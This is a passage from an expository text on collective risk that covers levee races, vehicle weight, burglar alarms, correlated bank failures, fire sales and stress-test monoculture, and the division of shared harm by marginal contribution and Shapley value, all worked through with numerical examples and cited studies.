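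In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could communicate their feelings and expectations, although this did not sway determined free riders. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports that groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew its location, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the location. If players know the threshold, each can see that a missing contribution will bring disaster. Under uncertainty about its location, a missing contribution only makes disaster somewhat more likely, and most of that extra risk falls on other people.

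## Protection that moves danger onto others

Some kinds of protection make other people less safe. A town that raises its levee can send the next flood across the river, and a heavy car protects its occupants partly by increasing the danger to people in the car it hits. Displaced risk is risk that one party's protection moves onto someone else. A party that ignores it will tend to buy too much protection. An airline, by contrast, may not screen its bags at all, since it gains nothing from making other airlines safer.

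In pure displacement, others lose as much as the protected party gains, so total harm stays the same and the money spent on protection is wasted for the group as a whole. If others lose more than the party gains, total harm rises, and everyone can end up in more danger if they all buy protection. If others lose less, total harm falls, and the protection is worthwhile if that reduction is worth more than its price.

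### Two towns and a river

Suppose two towns face each other across a river that has a 10% chance of flooding each year. A flood breaks through the lower levee, or either one with equal probability if they are the same height, and causes damage of 100. Raising a levee costs a town 2 a year. If either town has raised its levee, the damage rises to 120, because the levee holds back water that would otherwise have spread out. The table shows each town's expected yearly cost, with town A's figure first.

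| | Town B: leaves its levee | Town B: raises it |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A: leaves its levee** | 5, 5 | 12, 2 |
| **Town A: raises it** | 2, 12 | 8, 8 |

When B leaves its levee alone, A pays 5 if it does the same and 2 if it raises its own. When B raises its levee, A pays 12 if it does nothing and 8 if it raises too. Raising is cheaper for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant choice, and the same is true for B. Both towns therefore raise their levees, and each pays 8 instead of the 5 it would have paid if neither had. Total expected flood damage rises from 10 to 12, and the towns spend another 4 on the levees.

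If the damage had stayed at 100, raising a levee would only shift risk to the other town. Both towns would still raise their levees, expected flood damage would still be 10, and each town would pay 7.

The towns are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the railway companies, but they need the opposite remedy. Thorough care by one railway company also made the other safer, whereas the first town to raise its levee cuts its own risk by 5 and adds 7 to the other town's. A subsidy for protection would have helped the railway companies, but here it would encourage the towns to build levees that increase each other's risk. The guardian should limit the height of the levees, or forbid either town to make floods worse for the other, which is the idea behind floodway rules.

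A higher price for raising levees would also help, because a raised levee isn't worth having for the two towns together even if it is free. Raising is worth 5 to a town whose neighbour has a low levee and 6 to one whose neighbour has a high one. At a price between 5 and 6, each town is content to keep its levee low as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

### Levee races

Real levees can send water across the river, but a higher pair of levees also contains more floods. *Game theory and risk-based leveed river system planning with noncooperation* (Hui, Lund and Madani, 2015) includes this benefit in a model that uses measurements from the Cosumnes River in California. In the model, two landholders on opposite banks each own a three-kilometre levee. When the river overflows, it does $8 million of damage on the side with the lower levee and spares the other side. The total cost of building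 levees and repairing flood damage is lowest if both levees are 2.7 metres high.

Hui and colleagues then let the landholders build in rounds, starting with no levees. In each round, a landholder builds 10 centimetres higher than the other's last height if the extra construction costs less than bearing the whole flood risk. Neither can lower a levee once it is built. The race ends with both levees at 4.7 metres. By the paper's cost formula, a levee of that height costs its owner about $0.67 million a year. With two levees of 3 metres, each landholder's total annual cost, including expected flood damage, would be $0.43 million. Even a landholder who built to 3.1 metres and bore the whole flood risk would pay only $0.52 million a year, so a landholder who foresaw the race would do better to stop building early.

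The figure of 4.7 metres depends on the model's assumptions and isn't a forecast. With steps of 5 centimetres instead of 10, the race ends at 6.05 metres, because a smaller step costs less but still moves the whole flood to the other bank. If the landholders are only exchanging proposals and can lower them again, they never settle. They raise their proposals in response to each other from 3.1 metres to 3.9, drop back to 3.1 and start again.

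The race makes floods rarer. The landholders stop building only when the river overflows less than once in 300 years on average, compared with about once in 50 years at 3.1 metres. A guardian concerned only with keeping flood damage below a limit would therefore have no reason to object, but one that wanted the lowest total cost would have stopped the building long before. In the game with two towns, the race fails by both standards. Whether a real river is more like the landholders' game or the towns' game depends partly on factors that Hui and colleagues leave out. They assume that levees fail only by overflowing, never by seepage, and that a flood does the same damage however high the water is.

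Something like this race took place on the Sacramento River between 1867 and 1880, according to histories cited by Hui and colleagues. Levee districts on opposite banks tried to outbuild each other. Eventually it became cheaper to demolish the levee across the river than to strengthen one's own, and some landholders attacked their neighbours' levees.

### Heavy vehicles

When two vehicles collide, the lighter one changes speed more, so its occupants are more likely to die. Buyers who want to be safe therefore have a reason to choose a heavier vehicle than other people drive.

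*The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) estimates that when drivers replace cars with large vehicles such as pickups and SUVs, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happen to other people for each fatal crash that the occupants of the large vehicles avoid. It also estimates that replacing a million cars with light trucks kills between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each year. The range is wide partly because crash records can't show how often the same driver would crash in a truck compared with a car.

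In an earlier draft, White (2002) used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 to compare crashes in which a car hit a larger vehicle with those in which it hit another car, adjusting for speed, seat belts, road type and the drivers' ages. The draft estimated the ratio of lives lost to lives saved at 2.6 for light trucks. For SUVs, counted separately, the ratio was only 0.44, meaning they would save more lives than they took. But only 16 crashes in the SUV sample killed an SUV occupant, too few to support a firm conclusion. White also pointed out that American negligence law holds everybody to the same standard of driving, so a careful driver pays nothing extra for the additional harm a heavier vehicle does.

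In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) examined more than ten million accident reports from eight states, using vehicle identification numbers to determine each vehicle's weight. An extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) on the striking vehicle raised the probability of a death in the struck vehicle by 40 to 50%, and protected the heavier vehicle's own occupants by roughly as much. Collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer, on average, than collisions between two light ones, so the extra weight moved danger onto the other vehicle's occupants with almost no reduction in the total.

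Heavy vehicles seem to endanger others because of their weight, not because their buyers drive more dangerously. In a draft of the paper, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) compared collisions between vehicles of equal weight. If the drivers were the problem, these collisions should have been deadlier when both vehicles were heavy, and they weren't. The estimated effect of weight was also similar when they used only the weight that extra passengers add to a vehicle.

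Anderson and Auffhammer put the cost that vehicle weight imposes on others at $136 billion a year, compared with a fleet of very small cars weighing 1,850 pounds each. Much of that cost is risk that drivers shift onto one another, and the main waste is the extra steel and fuel. The figure therefore doesn't measure the harm that a lighter fleet would prevent. Anderson and Auffhammer expect that deaths and serious injuries would not rise if every vehicle lost 1,000 pounds, but they don't predict a large fall.

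White's ratio of at least 4.3 to 1 is far above a ratio of about 1 to 1, probably in part because White counts pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from anybody's heavy vehicle. Light trucks also do extra damage for reasons other than weight. In their 2011 draft, Anderson and Auffhammer found that being hit by a light truck was deadlier than being hit by a car of the same weight.

More recent evidence comes from electric cars, which typically weigh about 20% more than comparable petrol cars. *Electric vehicles reduce driver injury severity but increase risk* (Lin, Tang and van Ommeren, 2026) covers over 300,000 two-vehicle collisions in California between 2017 and 2024. Driving an electric car cut a driver's risk of serious or fatal injury by 18%, while colliding with one raised it by 13%, though the estimate of the increase is less certain. Both effects disappeared once the researchers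 allowed for weight. An extra 10% of vehicle weight lowered the driver's own risk by 0.106 percentage points and raised the other driver's by 0.099, from an average of 1.11%. This agrees well with Anderson and Auffhammer's result, which came from different states and an earlier period.

The average hides a large difference between light and heavy vehicles, according to *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The institute calculated deaths per million vehicles registered for a year.

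| 500 pounds added to | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it hits |
|---|---|---|
| A car of below-average weight | 17 fewer | About 1 more |
| A pickup of above-average weight | About 1 fewer | 7 more |

Extra weight therefore mostly reduces overall risk in a small car but raises it in a big pickup. These rates also depend on how often people crash and who buys which vehicle, so they isolate the effect of weight less well than the collision studies do.

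Better design can sometimes reduce displaced risk without taking away the protection that caused it. From 2009, carmakers voluntarily changed the front ends of SUVs and pickups so that they would meet a car's crumple zone instead of riding over it. In 2011–16, when some older designs were still in the sample, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. In 2017–22, they were 20% more likely to die. IIHS attributes much of the improvement to the redesign, along with stronger cars and side airbags.

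Pedestrians can't protect themselves by matching the size of larger cars. The European Transport Safety Council's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* reports a projection that, if cars keep growing, about 2,600 more pedestrians and other vulnerable road users will die in Europe from 2026 to 2040 than if new cars gradually return to their 2010–15 size.

### Visible alarms and hidden trackers

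Whether protection moves risk onto others can depend on who knows about the protection. Kunreuther and Heal consider a burglar who chooses at random among the houses that don't advertise an alarm. Suppose there are ten identical houses and one burglary a year, which costs the victim 1,000, so each household expects to lose 100 a year. If one household installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the burglar goes elsewhere, and the other nine each expect to lose about 111.

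Each new alarm increases the danger to the households without one. Suppose an alarm costs 150 a year. At first nobody buys one, since it would prevent an expected loss of only 100. But if four households get alarms for some other reason, the other six each expect to lose 167, so they buy alarms too. This is tipping, as with the airlines, but here it leads ten households to spend 1,500 a year to avoid a loss of 1,000. If the burglar moves to the next street, the loss of 1,000 still occurs there.

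Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, a hidden tracking system for recovering stolen cars, so installing one makes every car riskier to steal instead of sending the thief to the car parked next to it. According to Kunreuther and Heal, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in 1998 that an additional LoJack in a high-crime area could bring society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, with less than 10% of those benefits going to the owner.

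On those figures, a dollar spent on LoJack could produce up to $15 of benefit, but less than $1.50 of it would go to the buyer. In a city where the total benefit was only $8, the buyer would get less than 80 cents and would have no financial reason to buy. The hidden tracker is therefore underprovided, like baggage screening, while the visible alarm can be overprovided. Owners may well prefer the alarm with the sign because it keeps thieves away from their own property. A guardian would do better to subsidise the tracker, though even hidden protection can displace some crime, since thieves might move to a city with fewer trackers.

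### Telling displacement from reduction

A party that looks only at its own losses can't distinguish displacement from reduction, since both make it safer. To tell them apart, the guardian has to measure harm to everyone affected, before and after the change. If party $i$'s precaution changes its own risk by $\Delta r_i$ and global risk by $\Delta R$, then, leaving aside fines and other transfers of money, the change in everybody else's risk is

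$$D_i=\Delta R-\Delta r_i.$$

If $D_i$ is positive, the precaution has displaced risk. The sign of $\Delta R$ shows whether the whole has become safer. The table applies both tests to one party acting alone and leaves out the cost of the precaution.

| Precaution | Own risk | Others' risk | Global risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough care on the railway | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Raised levee, damage stays at 100 | −5 | +5 | 0 |
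| Raised levee, damage rises to 120 | −5 | +7 | +2 |

Estimates of the danger moved onto others can easily leave people out. Anderson and Auffhammer estimated that vehicle weight costs others $79 billion a year when they counted only collisions between two vehicles. The estimate rose to $136 billion when they added pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and collisions among three or more vehicles.

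Comparing the total before with the total after is not enough either, because other things change in the meantime. White criticises earlier studies that used state or national totals, one of which concluded that more SUVs and light trucks meant fewer deaths. Seat belts, airbags and stronger doors spread over the same years and could have caused the fall by themselves. The proper comparison is with what would have happened without the heavier vehicles, which is why White and later researchers compared individual crashes.

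Whether a protective change makes the whole group safer can also depend on how many parties have made it. White invents a town with 1,000 vehicles and ten crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if there is one of each. With only light vehicles, crashes cost $150 a year. As people switch to heavy ones, the cost rises to $190 when 40% have switched, then falls to $100 when everybody has. A guardian who measured at 40% would find that heavy vehicles had made the town less safe, even though a complete switch would make it safer than it was at the start. Anderson and Auffhammer's data give little support for that improvement, since they found that collisions between two heavy vehicles are no safer than those between two light ones.

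### Moving risk to where it does less harm

Displacing a flood can reduce total damage if the water goes where it does less harm. Suppose farmland replaces one of the two towns, and a flood there does damage of 40 instead of 100. With equal levees, expected damage is 5 for the town and 2 for the farmers. If the town raises its levee, every flood goes to the farmland and does 20% more damage, or 48. The town's expected damage falls to zero and the farmers' rises to 4.8. Total expected damage falls from 7 to 4.8, a saving of 2.2, which is just enough to justify spending 2 on the levee.

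Hui and colleagues get the same result in their model when a flood would do $20 million of damage on an urban bank and $8 million on a rural one. In the cheapest plan, the urban levee is 2.8 metres high and the rural one 2.7, so any overflow floods the rural side. Without cooperation, the two sides compete to build higher and end up with levees of 4.8 and 4.7 metres.

Moving a risk can also make sense when the party taking it on is better able to reduce it, as with hazard transfers under the European railway regulation. But those transfers require that party's agreement, and the farmers haven't agreed to take on the risk.

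They can also reasonably object to measuring harm by the value of property. A guardian who does this will tend to send the water wherever property is cheapest, which is often where people are poorest. A loss of 40 could ruin a farmer, while a richer town might recover from a loss of 100. Hui and colleagues also note that landholders who are averse to risk will mind a flood more than its expected cost suggests.

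Compensation would partly meet the objection. Its levee saves the town 3 a year, net of construction, and costs the farmers 2.8. If the town pays the farmers 2.9 a year to keep their levee low, both sides come out slightly ahead on average. But Hui and colleagues observe that political barriers and the cost of reaching a deal often prevent such payments. Without a deal, the farmers can cut their own bill from 4.8 to 4.4 by raising their levee too, but this raises the town's bill to 8, more than it paid before either side built.

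## When each party becomes safer and joint failure more likely

A bank that spreads its investments more widely doesn't make any other bank more likely to fail, whereas a raised levee sends the flood to someone in particular. But banks that all spread their money in the same way tend to fail at the same time, which can make the whole system more dangerous. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) call this the regulator's dilemma in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. The investments that make each bank safest may also make it most likely that several fail at once, and the economic disruption tends to grow out of proportion to the number of failures.

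According to the review *Systemic Risk* (2019), the prevailing view before the 2007–09 crisis was that if diversification made each bank safer, it would automatically make the financial system safer too.

### Two banks and two assets

Suppose two banks can invest in two assets, A and B, perhaps loans to farmers and loans to shipowners. Each year, each asset independently has an 8% chance of a moderate loss and a 2% chance of a severe one. A bank with all its money in one asset fails if that asset has either kind of loss. A bank with half its money in each fails only if at least one asset has a severe loss or both have moderate losses in the same year.

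If bank 1 holds only A and bank 2 holds only B, each fails whenever its asset suffers a loss of either size, which has a 10% probability. Both fail with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%.

If both banks hold half of each asset, each bank fails when at least one asset has a severe loss ($1-0.98^2=3.96\%$) or both have moderate losses ($0.08^2=0.64\%$), a total probability of 4.6%. Because the two banks now hold the same assets, they always fail together.

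| | Exactly one fails | Both fail | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both specialised | 18% | 1% | 0.200 |
| One specialised, one diversified | 9% | 2.8% | 0.146 |
| Both diversified | 0% | 4.6% | 0.092 |

Diversifying cuts a bank's chance of failure from 10% to 4.6% whatever the other bank does, so both will diversify. Neither would find a problem by studying its own risk, or even the other bank's. Only the probability of joint failure gets worse, and it is more than four times as high as before.

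### How fast the harm has to grow

Whether this matters depends on how much worse two failures are than one. Suppose that $k$ failures together cost $k^s$. If $s$ is 1, two failures cost twice as much as one, and if $s$ is 2 they cost four times as much. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) borrows this cost function from Beale and colleagues. With the probabilities above, the expected costs are:

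$$\text{specialised: } 0.18+0.01\times2^s \qquad \text{diversified: } 0.046\times2^s$$

The two arrangements are equally good when $2^s=5$, that is, when $s$ is about 2.3. Specialising is better only if a double failure is more than five times as bad as a single one.

| $s$ | Cost of two failures | Expected cost, specialised | Expected cost, diversified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
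| 2 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The dilemma disappears whenever cost is linear in the number of failures ($s=1$). The expected number of failures is always the sum of the banks' separate probabilities of failing, however closely their fortunes are linked, so a bank that lowers its own probability lowers the total by the same amount. The dilemma therefore requires cost to grow faster than the number of failures, and the row for $s=2$ shows that somewhat faster growth may not be enough.

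There is good reason to expect some growth of this kind. When one bank fails, others can take over its customers and buy its loans, but if all the banks have failed, none is left to do so. It is much harder to say whether the ratio is three or eight, and in this example what the guardian should do depends on which it is.

The dilemma also arises only if losses can be too big for a diversified bank to absorb. Suppose each asset has a 10% chance of a moderate loss and severe losses never happen. Two half-and-half banks then fail only when both assets lose value, which has a probability of 1%. Specialised banks fail together just as often but can also fail separately, so diversifying is better at every value of $s$.

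The measure of displaced risk used for the levees also applies here. Let $s$ be 3, and let each bank bear a cost of 1 if it fails. When the first bank diversifies, its own risk falls by 0.054 and global risk rises by the same amount, from 0.26 to 0.314. Everyone else's risk therefore rises by 0.108. The other bank's own risk is unchanged, so the whole increase falls on depositors, borrowers, taxpayers and anyone else who suffers when the whole banking system stops working.

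### Diversifying in different ways

Banks can also differ without specialising. Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators give banks incentives for "a more diverse diversification", in which each bank spreads its risks differently from the rest. In their models, two numbers largely explain the expected cost to the system: the distance $D$ between the banks' holdings and the imbalance $G$, which reflects how unevenly the investments are spread over the assets.

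A simple way to calculate the distance between two banks is to add up the differences in their portfolio shares and halve the result. This gives 1 for the two specialised banks and 0 for the two diversified ones. But distance alone doesn't determine how often banks fail together. Two banks that hold only asset A are also at distance 0, yet they fail together 10% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the diversified pair. A guardian could therefore set a minimum for $D$ and a maximum for $G$. It could calculate both measures from the exposures of individual banks, without modelling the whole economy.

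Suppose each of the two banks fails if it loses 10% of its investments, and that a moderate loss takes 10% of an asset's value and a severe one 20%. Bank 1 puts three quarters of its money into A and a quarter into B, and bank 2 does the reverse. A severe loss on A then costs bank 1 15%, which makes it fail, but costs bank 2 only 5%. Across all combinations of losses, each bank fails with probability 2.8% and both fail with probability 1%. The banks fail less often than with half-and-half portfolios, and fail together no more often than with specialised ones. The guardian only has to stop the two banks from favouring the same asset, since they would then fail together 2.8% of the time.

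This result is slightly too optimistic. Any uneven split of the money does equally well here only because the example allows just two sizes of loss. If a severe loss takes 40% of an asset's value, even a bank with a quarter of its money in that asset fails. The mirror-image banks then fail together 4.6% of the time, as often as the half-and-half ones, and the guardian faces the original trade-off again. How much safety a bank must give up to differ from the other depends on how bad the worst losses are.

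### Selling at the same time

In the example, the losses come from outside the banking system. Parties can also create losses themselves when they all protect themselves in the same way. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses its title phrase for risk from shocks that arise and grow within a system, as opposed to exogenous risk, which comes from outside. Endogenous risk appears wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

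Their first illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and the pushes of a thousand people walking at random should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everybody adjusted their balance at the same moment to avoid falling over, and this pushed the bridge further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and much faster when ten more joined them.

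In a market, a limit on risk can work like the walkers' sense of balance. Suppose each bank limits its investments to ten times its capital, and starts with capital of 10 and investments of 100. If prices fall by 1%, the bank has investments of 99 and capital of 9, so it must sell 9, or about 9% of what it holds, to get down to its new limit of 90. This is prudent, and if only one small bank does it, the sale won't noticeably affect anyone else.

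Now suppose that banks with this limit own the whole market, and outside buyers want a price cut of 0.1% for every 1% of it that they take. The first round of sales lowers prices by about another 0.9%, which forces a second round nearly as large, and so on. If $x$ is the initial fall and $\lambda$ is the percentage price cut when the banks sell 1% of their holdings, the total fall is roughly

$$\frac{x}{1-9\lambda}.$$

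With $\lambda=0.1$, an initial fall of 1% grows to a total fall of 10%. If the banks own only half the market and the other owners do not trade, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the total fall is 1.8%, less than a fifth as large. If $\lambda$ is above 1/9, prices keep falling until buyers step in on better terms.

Many firms make this worse by using limits based on recent price movements. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand) describes how falling prices raise measured risk, which leads firms to cut their exposures further. In the example, the permitted multiple of ten shrinks just as the banks are struggling to meet it.

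Danielsson and Shin trace this pattern in the stock market crash of October 1987. Some funds used portfolio insurance, a method of capping losses by selling shares as prices fall. Formal programmes of this kind covered about $100 billion, or 3% of the market's value. In the three trading days before the crash, the market fell by about 10%, which required the programmes to sell some $12 billion. The funds had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend, so they still had about $8 billion to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October. Portfolio insurance works only if a fund can sell at close to the current price, and the funds were about to make that impossible by all selling at once.

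In 1998 many investors had made the same trade, rather than following the same rule. They had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened that October, they rushed to buy yen to repay their loans, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. That week it lost about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. Danielsson and Shin take this as a sign that the repayment of yen loans caused the fall. That seems right, because bad news about the dollar itself should have lowered it against both currencies.

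A regulator can sometimes stop such a spiral by relaxing the limit. British life insurers had to pass a test showing they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended the test for several weeks, so insurers no longer had to sell shares to pass it. The suspension removed a safeguard for each insurer's customers at a dangerous moment, to protect everyone from the sales the safeguard would have caused.

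Danielsson and Shin accept that a firm can safely treat risk as exogenous when traders hold diverse opinions and positions. Trading is then like roulette, where bets don't affect the wheel. When most traders have taken the same side, it is more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do.

Forced sales also complicate the case against diversification. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) points out that a firm with many assets suffers less from a fall in any one of them, but other firms' sales can hurt it through more assets. Results therefore differ between models. In *Systemic Risk Analysis of Multi-Layer Financial Network System*, risk to the whole banking system rises when banks concentrate their assets in a single market. *Market Efficient Portfolios in a Systemic Economy* (2020) finds that full diversification is efficient if the assets face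 similar shocks and the banks differ in their importance to the system. The more alike the banks are in importance, the further the efficient holdings are from full diversification.

### Evidence from stress tests

The best evidence on real banks comes from stress tests, which regulators introduced to make banks safer. In the United States, the central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), applies its own model to each large bank's holdings to estimate how much capital the bank would have left after a hypothetical recession. A bank that falls short may have to stop paying dividends, so banks have a reason to avoid loans that do badly in the Fed's model. Because the Fed uses the same model for every large bank, they all have a reason to avoid the same loans.

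In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, a 2020 working paper, Bräuning and Fillat used confidential records of nearly all the individual business loans of the largest American banks. For each pair of banks, they compared how the loans were divided by credit rating, industry, region and maturity. After regulatory stress tests began in 2011, tested banks' portfolios became more than 5% more similar on average, while those of large untested banks hardly changed. Banks that did poorly on the tests tended to start with unusual portfolios, and then moved towards those of the banks that had done well.

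Each bank had generally become more diversified across industries and regions. But because the banks had all diversified in a similar way, their combined portfolio had become more concentrated. This is close to what the regulator's dilemma predicts. To separate the banks' decisions from changes in demand for loans, the researchers compared loans to the same firm from different banks. Banks with poor results cut their lending relative to the others, particularly for the types of loan that did badly in the tests. The published version, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (2025), concludes that the banks' contributions to systemic risk rose.

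Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, looked at share prices instead. They removed market-wide movements from banks' share returns and measured how closely the remaining returns of each pair of banks moved together. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008, and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. By the end of 2019 it reached about 0.40. But the correlation among tested banks rose by only 0.08 to 0.10 relative to untested banks, so the tests probably explain much less than the whole increase. The more persuasive evidence is that after banks failed a test, their shares began to move more like those of the other tested banks. It is hard to think of another cause that would affect only those banks at that moment.

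They also found that tested banks had become more exposed to a source of risk unrelated to the factors in the tests. This is worrying because a bank can reduce the risks a regulator measures by taking on unmeasured ones. If several banks do this in the same way, they could all pass the test and still fail together.

These findings don't prove that the tests made the banking system more dangerous. The studies show that the banks' portfolios became more similar, as in the two-bank example, but they can't show whether joint failure became more or less likely. Bräuning and Fillat note that the banks also held more capital and had smaller shortfalls under stress, so each was less likely to fail. The probability of joint failure could therefore have fallen even though the portfolios were more correlated.

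A common stress test doesn't always make banks more alike. *Gaming the Test?* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, 2025) compared banks in the European Union's 2021 and 2023 tests with similar banks that weren't tested and, unlike the American studies, found that portfolio similarity fell around the tests. It also found signs that banks, especially those that went on to score badly, had temporarily improved their capital ratios beforehand. The study covers shorter periods than the American ones, so its result may reflect these temporary adjustments, or the European test may simply have different effects.

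### The same models and the same suppliers

In October 2025, the Fed proposed to disclose the models it uses in the American tests and invite comments on them every year. Michael Barr, one of the Fed's governors, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He warned that banks would invest less in their own ways of assessing risk and rely on the Fed's, producing a "model monoculture". They might also crowd into assets whose risks the published models understated. When every bank uses the same model, an error in it can endanger all of them instead of just one. Barr added that the test already leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once.

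*Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) gives the argument some theoretical support. In its model, the regulator has imperfect information and mistakes some sound banks for risky ones. To avoid this, banks choose portfolios that the regulator considers safe, which makes the system less diversified. Once the regulator has tested the banks, it always does best to publish the results. But it might do better to commit in advance to not publishing them, because banks would then have less reason to choose similar portfolios.

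The Fed finalized its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1, with Barr voting against, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Federal Reserve (2026) says it wants more transparency and accountability, and less volatile capital requirements. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, the Fed expects yearly swings in those requirements to fall by about half, with no material change in their total. One of the reforms may work slightly against a monoculture, since banks with large trading operations will now face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count.

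Banks had begun to rely more on the Fed's models before this. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a trade press article, notes that earlier reforms had reduced the pressure on most banks to produce stress-test figures with their own models.

Relying on the same supplier creates the same problem. Suppose ten banks each run their own computer system, and each system independently has a 2% chance of a serious breakdown in a given month. A specialist firm offers to run all ten banks on a single system with a 0.5% chance of a breakdown. Each bank that accepts cuts its own risk to a quarter of what it was. If all ten accept, the expected number of banks out of action falls from 0.2 to 0.05, so if harm is proportional to the number of banks affected, this is an excellent deal for everybody. But if harm grows with the square of that number, the expected harm rises from about 0.24 to 0.5 times the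 harm of a single bank's breakdown, because all ten banks go down whenever the shared system does. The shared system would then reduce expected harm only if its chance of a breakdown were below about 0.24%.

### The price of enforced difference

A guardian could order banks to differ to reduce the danger from similarity, but each bank would then be more likely to fail. In the two-bank example, a ban on diversification would raise each bank's chance of failure from 4.6% to 10% and more than double the expected number of failures. The customers of a bank that failed alone would bear losses for the benefit of the public at large. The guardian also can't be sure that the ban helps unless it knows $s$, which measures how fast harm grows. If it assumed 3 and the true value was 2, the ban would raise the expected cost to the system from 0.18 to 0.22.

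Such an order would also have the regulator choosing portfolios. In *Market Efficient Portfolios in a Systemic Economy*, a central planner does this, allocating holdings according to each bank's significance for the system. A real regulator would have to decide which bank gets the farmers and which gets the shipowners, perhaps knowing less about either business than the banks do. It would also become unclear who owns the risk. The bank would still be accountable for its loans after part of the authority to choose them had moved to the regulator, so if the shipping loans went bad, the bank could fairly reply that it didn't choose them.

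The Financial Services Forum represents the largest American banks. In *Resilience through diversification*, it uses stress-test results from 2013 to 2026 to argue that its members are among the most diversified banks tested, and that such banks support financial stability. The Forum has an interest in that conclusion, and its evidence concerns only how risks are spread within each bank. Bräuning and Fillat found that individual banks can become more diversified while the system as a whole becomes more concentrated.

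The objection to regulators choosing banks' portfolios is strong when they would order banks to hold particular assets, but weaker when they would only stop pushing banks toward the same ones. A common stress test already influences what banks hold, even though nobody intended it to. Romano (2019) similarly argues that if harmonised international rules lead banks everywhere into the same strategy and it goes badly wrong, the damage spreads worldwide instead of staying within one regulator's territory. Letting rules vary between countries would give up some consistency, but nobody would have to assign assets to banks.

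A milder remedy is to vary the tests. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends using several scenarios, because one can't cover all the relevant risks, and having banks and supervisors each build their own models. A bank that faces several scenarios gains less by arranging its portfolio around any one of them. This costs more in staff and computing, and the banks may still end up with similar portfolios if they all see the same opportunities.

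Incentives of the kind Beale and colleagues have in mind go further. For example, a regulator could allow a bank to hold less capital if its portfolio differs from the others', and let the bank decide whether the difference is worth it. In the two-bank example, a bank saves an expected 0.054 by diversifying, so a reward for staying different would have no effect if it were worth less than that.

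## How much of a shared risk belongs to each party

A regulator that wants to reward a bank for being different has to decide how much of the system's risk to attribute to that bank. Any guardian that sets charges, limits or targets has the same problem, because it can give orders only to the parties, not to the system. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, point out that regulators want to limit risk to the whole banking system, but capital requirements apply to individual banks.

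### Marginal contribution and Shapley value

A party's marginal contribution is the change in global risk when it adds its activity and the others' activities stay the same. (Some AI developers assess their models this way, against what competitors' models already make possible.) If $v(S)$ is the harm when only the parties in group $S$ are active, then party $i$ adds

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

A party's marginal contribution, the harm it adds by joining a group $S$, can depend heavily on who is already in $S$. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging this contribution over every order in which the parties could join one at a time, weighting all orders equally. This average is the party's Shapley value. The values add up to the total harm because the contributions do so in each order.

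Suppose two factories discharge waste into a lake, and killing all the fish does 100 units of harm. If either factory's waste is enough to kill all the fish, each factory adds no harm when the other is already discharging. Each one's marginal contribution is therefore 0, even though together they cause 100 units of harm. If instead each factory's waste is harmless alone but the two react to form a poison, each factory adds 100 when the other is already discharging. The marginal contributions then add up to 200, twice the actual harm.

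With lethal waste, the first factory to join adds 100 and the second adds 0. With reacting waste, the first adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each factory joins first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 50 in both cases.

| | Harm if one discharges | Harm if both do | Marginal contribution of each, given the other | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lethal waste** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
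| **Reacting waste** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The Shapley values are the same whether each factory's waste is lethal by itself or only when it reacts with the other's, although the guardian has to stop both factories to save the fish in the first case and only one in the second.

### What happens if the parties pay their shares

Suppose the waste reacts, and either factory can clean up its discharge for 60. This is worth doing because it prevents harm of 100. But if the guardian charges each factory its Shapley value, a factory that cleans up saves only 50, so neither does, and the fish die even though the charges add up to the full harm. If the guardian instead charged each factory its marginal contribution of 100, one of them would have reason to clean up. But if both polluted anyway, the guardian would collect 200 for harm of 100.

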